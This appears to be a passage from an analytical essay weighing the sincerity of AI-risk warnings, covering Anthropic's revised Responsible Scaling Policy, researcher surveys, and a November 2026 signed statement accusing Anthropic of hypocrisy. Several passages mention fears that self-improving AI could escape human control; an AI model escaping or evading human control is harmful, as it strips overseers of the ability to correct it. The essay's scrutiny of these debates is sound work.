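People who build AI can profit from warning about it. Warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that the product is very powerful, which can impress investors. Such warnings may also help a company influence the rules it will have to follow. Van Erven suspected that talk of extinction served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the regulated company.

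A call for a joint slowdown is especially easy for a leading company to support. A laboratory six months ahead of its rival would end up six months behind if it alone stopped for a year, but would keep its lead if both stopped. Its chief executive can sincerely believe that a joint slowdown would make the world safer while knowing that it would also protect the company's position.

Defenders of the warnings point to the employees who signed. *Pacing the Frontier* says every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Many signers stand to gain if their employers grow quickly, so they were asking for something that could cost them money. But signing carries little risk when the chief executive has signed too, or when the signer is anonymous. Coxon's resignation is stronger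 evidence of sincerity because he gave up his job.

A company can profit from describing a real danger as well as from exaggerating one, so its motives don't settle whether its warnings are true. They are still a reason to give its testimony less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting it.

When John Schulman signed, he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government got involved. His suggestion offers a practical way to tell whether a company believes its own warnings, because a company that does could start this work without waiting for anyone.

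Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it couldn't take those precautions. Its stated reason, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz called this an excuse and objected that the company could now release a model without having to pass any check first.

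The company gives the same reason that the July signers gave for needing the government's help. It may be correct, since a pause by one company could give the lead to a more careless one. But a company that just wanted to stay ahead would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued on the institute's site that Anthropic had focused on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to harm from existing chatbots, such as ordinary errors. She thought the company was now giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used as marketing. Mowshowitz came to distrust the same document, but he wants Anthropic to take catastrophe more seriously.

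### Famous voices and ordinary researchers

Executives, even sincere ones, are a tiny part of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues, social scientists who study science and technology, describe a "concentration of discursive power", in which the media amplify a few technology leaders and prominent scientists while ordinary researchers go largely unheard. They think this simplifies the debate and makes the public feel excluded from it.

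Some of their results support this. Two thirds of the researchers in their 2024 survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do. Only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. The statements that executives have signed give no indication of these views, and executives have obvious reasons not to mention them.

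The London team goes further and recommends that policymakers work on harms already of clear public concern, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This recommendation relies partly on its 3% figure for existential risk. The usual reply is that how common a worry is within a profession doesn't measure how large the danger is. Suppose 100 engineers work on a bridge, and 97 of them worry most about the budget while three worry most about a crack. The city should ask whether those three have inspected that part of the bridge, rather than ignore the crack because so few engineers named it.

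The same reply applies to the famous signers. If numbers can't establish how dangerous AI is, neither can Nobel prizes, so a minister should ask both groups what they have seen. Employees of the largest laboratories have an advantage in answering, since they work with models few other people can examine.

O'Donovan and colleagues expected the people closest to a technology to be the least certain about it, and they conclude that their survey supports this. But 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and many people building the most capable models work elsewhere. The July signers were close to the technology. They admitted that it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up AI research, but they were certain enough to ask a government to act. They don't refute the theory, because they had chosen to sign and did so two years later, after much more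 progress.

The London team acknowledges that its survey was available only in English, that people who find such questions interesting were probably more likely to respond, and that respondents may have understood the same terms differently. The team also expects researchers' views to become harder to learn as more of the work moves into companies that prefer secrecy. Statements by employees are one of the few ways to hear from researchers at those companies.

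### The statement against Anthropic

By late 2026, people who worried about AI were also arguing about who could speak for them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

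On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics turned this complaint into a signed statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised it. The same nonprofit had collected Amodei's signature on the extinction statement three years earlier.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to gain power.

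*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. *AISN #86*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The signers vary widely in their professions and their views on AI. They include Nate Soares and the founders of PauseAI, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed. Dietterich had refused to answer ESPAI because he found it too alarmist, but he signed this objection to how a company handles extinction risk.

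Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in a press comment quoted by Constantin that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They could all sign because the text names an opponent but proposes no remedy. Verdon and PauseAI could never agree on a law about self-improving AI, but each can object to a company that warns about it and builds it. The wording on lobbying is also broad. Constantin reports that when the center announced the statement, it accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers complain only of "self-serving regulation", which someone who wants hardly any regulation can also oppose.

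The signers are right that Anthropic weakened a pledge, since it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is less convincing. The company published the new policy with its reasons, and Mowshowitz, who disliked the change, thought it had been more explicit than before about its intention to keep up with the race.

The charge about investors is partly a matter of interpretation. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warning may reflect legal caution as much as moral concern. The center objects that Anthropic also presented recursive self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages. If so, the company described the same technology as a danger and as a reason to buy its shares, and both descriptions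 could be accurate.

The claim that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is the hardest to assess, because the statement sets no standard for a safe one. The signers do not claim that OpenAI or Google is safer. The organisers write in the introduction that they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, and that its rivals are racing too. The accusation is mainly one of hypocrisy. The text does not rank laboratories, although Adler's remark shows that some researchers would rank Anthropic last.

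Some of the critics also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on openly shared models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Readers who discount Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial motives have the same reason to discount these two signatures a little. That reason doesn't apply to most of the mathematicians and philosophers on the list, but few of them have inside knowledge of any AI company.

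In response to Nolan, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and that it remained committed to this. The spokesperson didn't mention the statement by name or answer its charges individually.

The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record. Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, but nothing links the fall to the statement. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the sale. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, a much more specific demand than any the signers had made.

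Earlier statements on AI risk owed much of their influence to being signed by both companies and their critics. In 2023 it was news that the heads of competing laboratories agreed with academics about the risk of extinction. The November statement also uses eminent signatories and a short text released all at once, but it does so to undermine a company's credibility on the subject. That may make executives warier of signing the next warning, since critics can later quote it against them. It could also make a signature a stronger commitment, if executives expect people to hold them to it.

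The July signers, including Amodei, feared that automated research could push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, and many of the November signers share that fear. They disagree about whether someone who believes this should be building AI. Amodei argues that staying out could leave AI to authoritarian governments, and that a careful company can push others to be careful too. The second claim can be checked against what Anthropic's rivals have done. His case is stronger if they have adopted precautions because Anthropic did, but the evidence favors his critics if they have mostly copied its speed.
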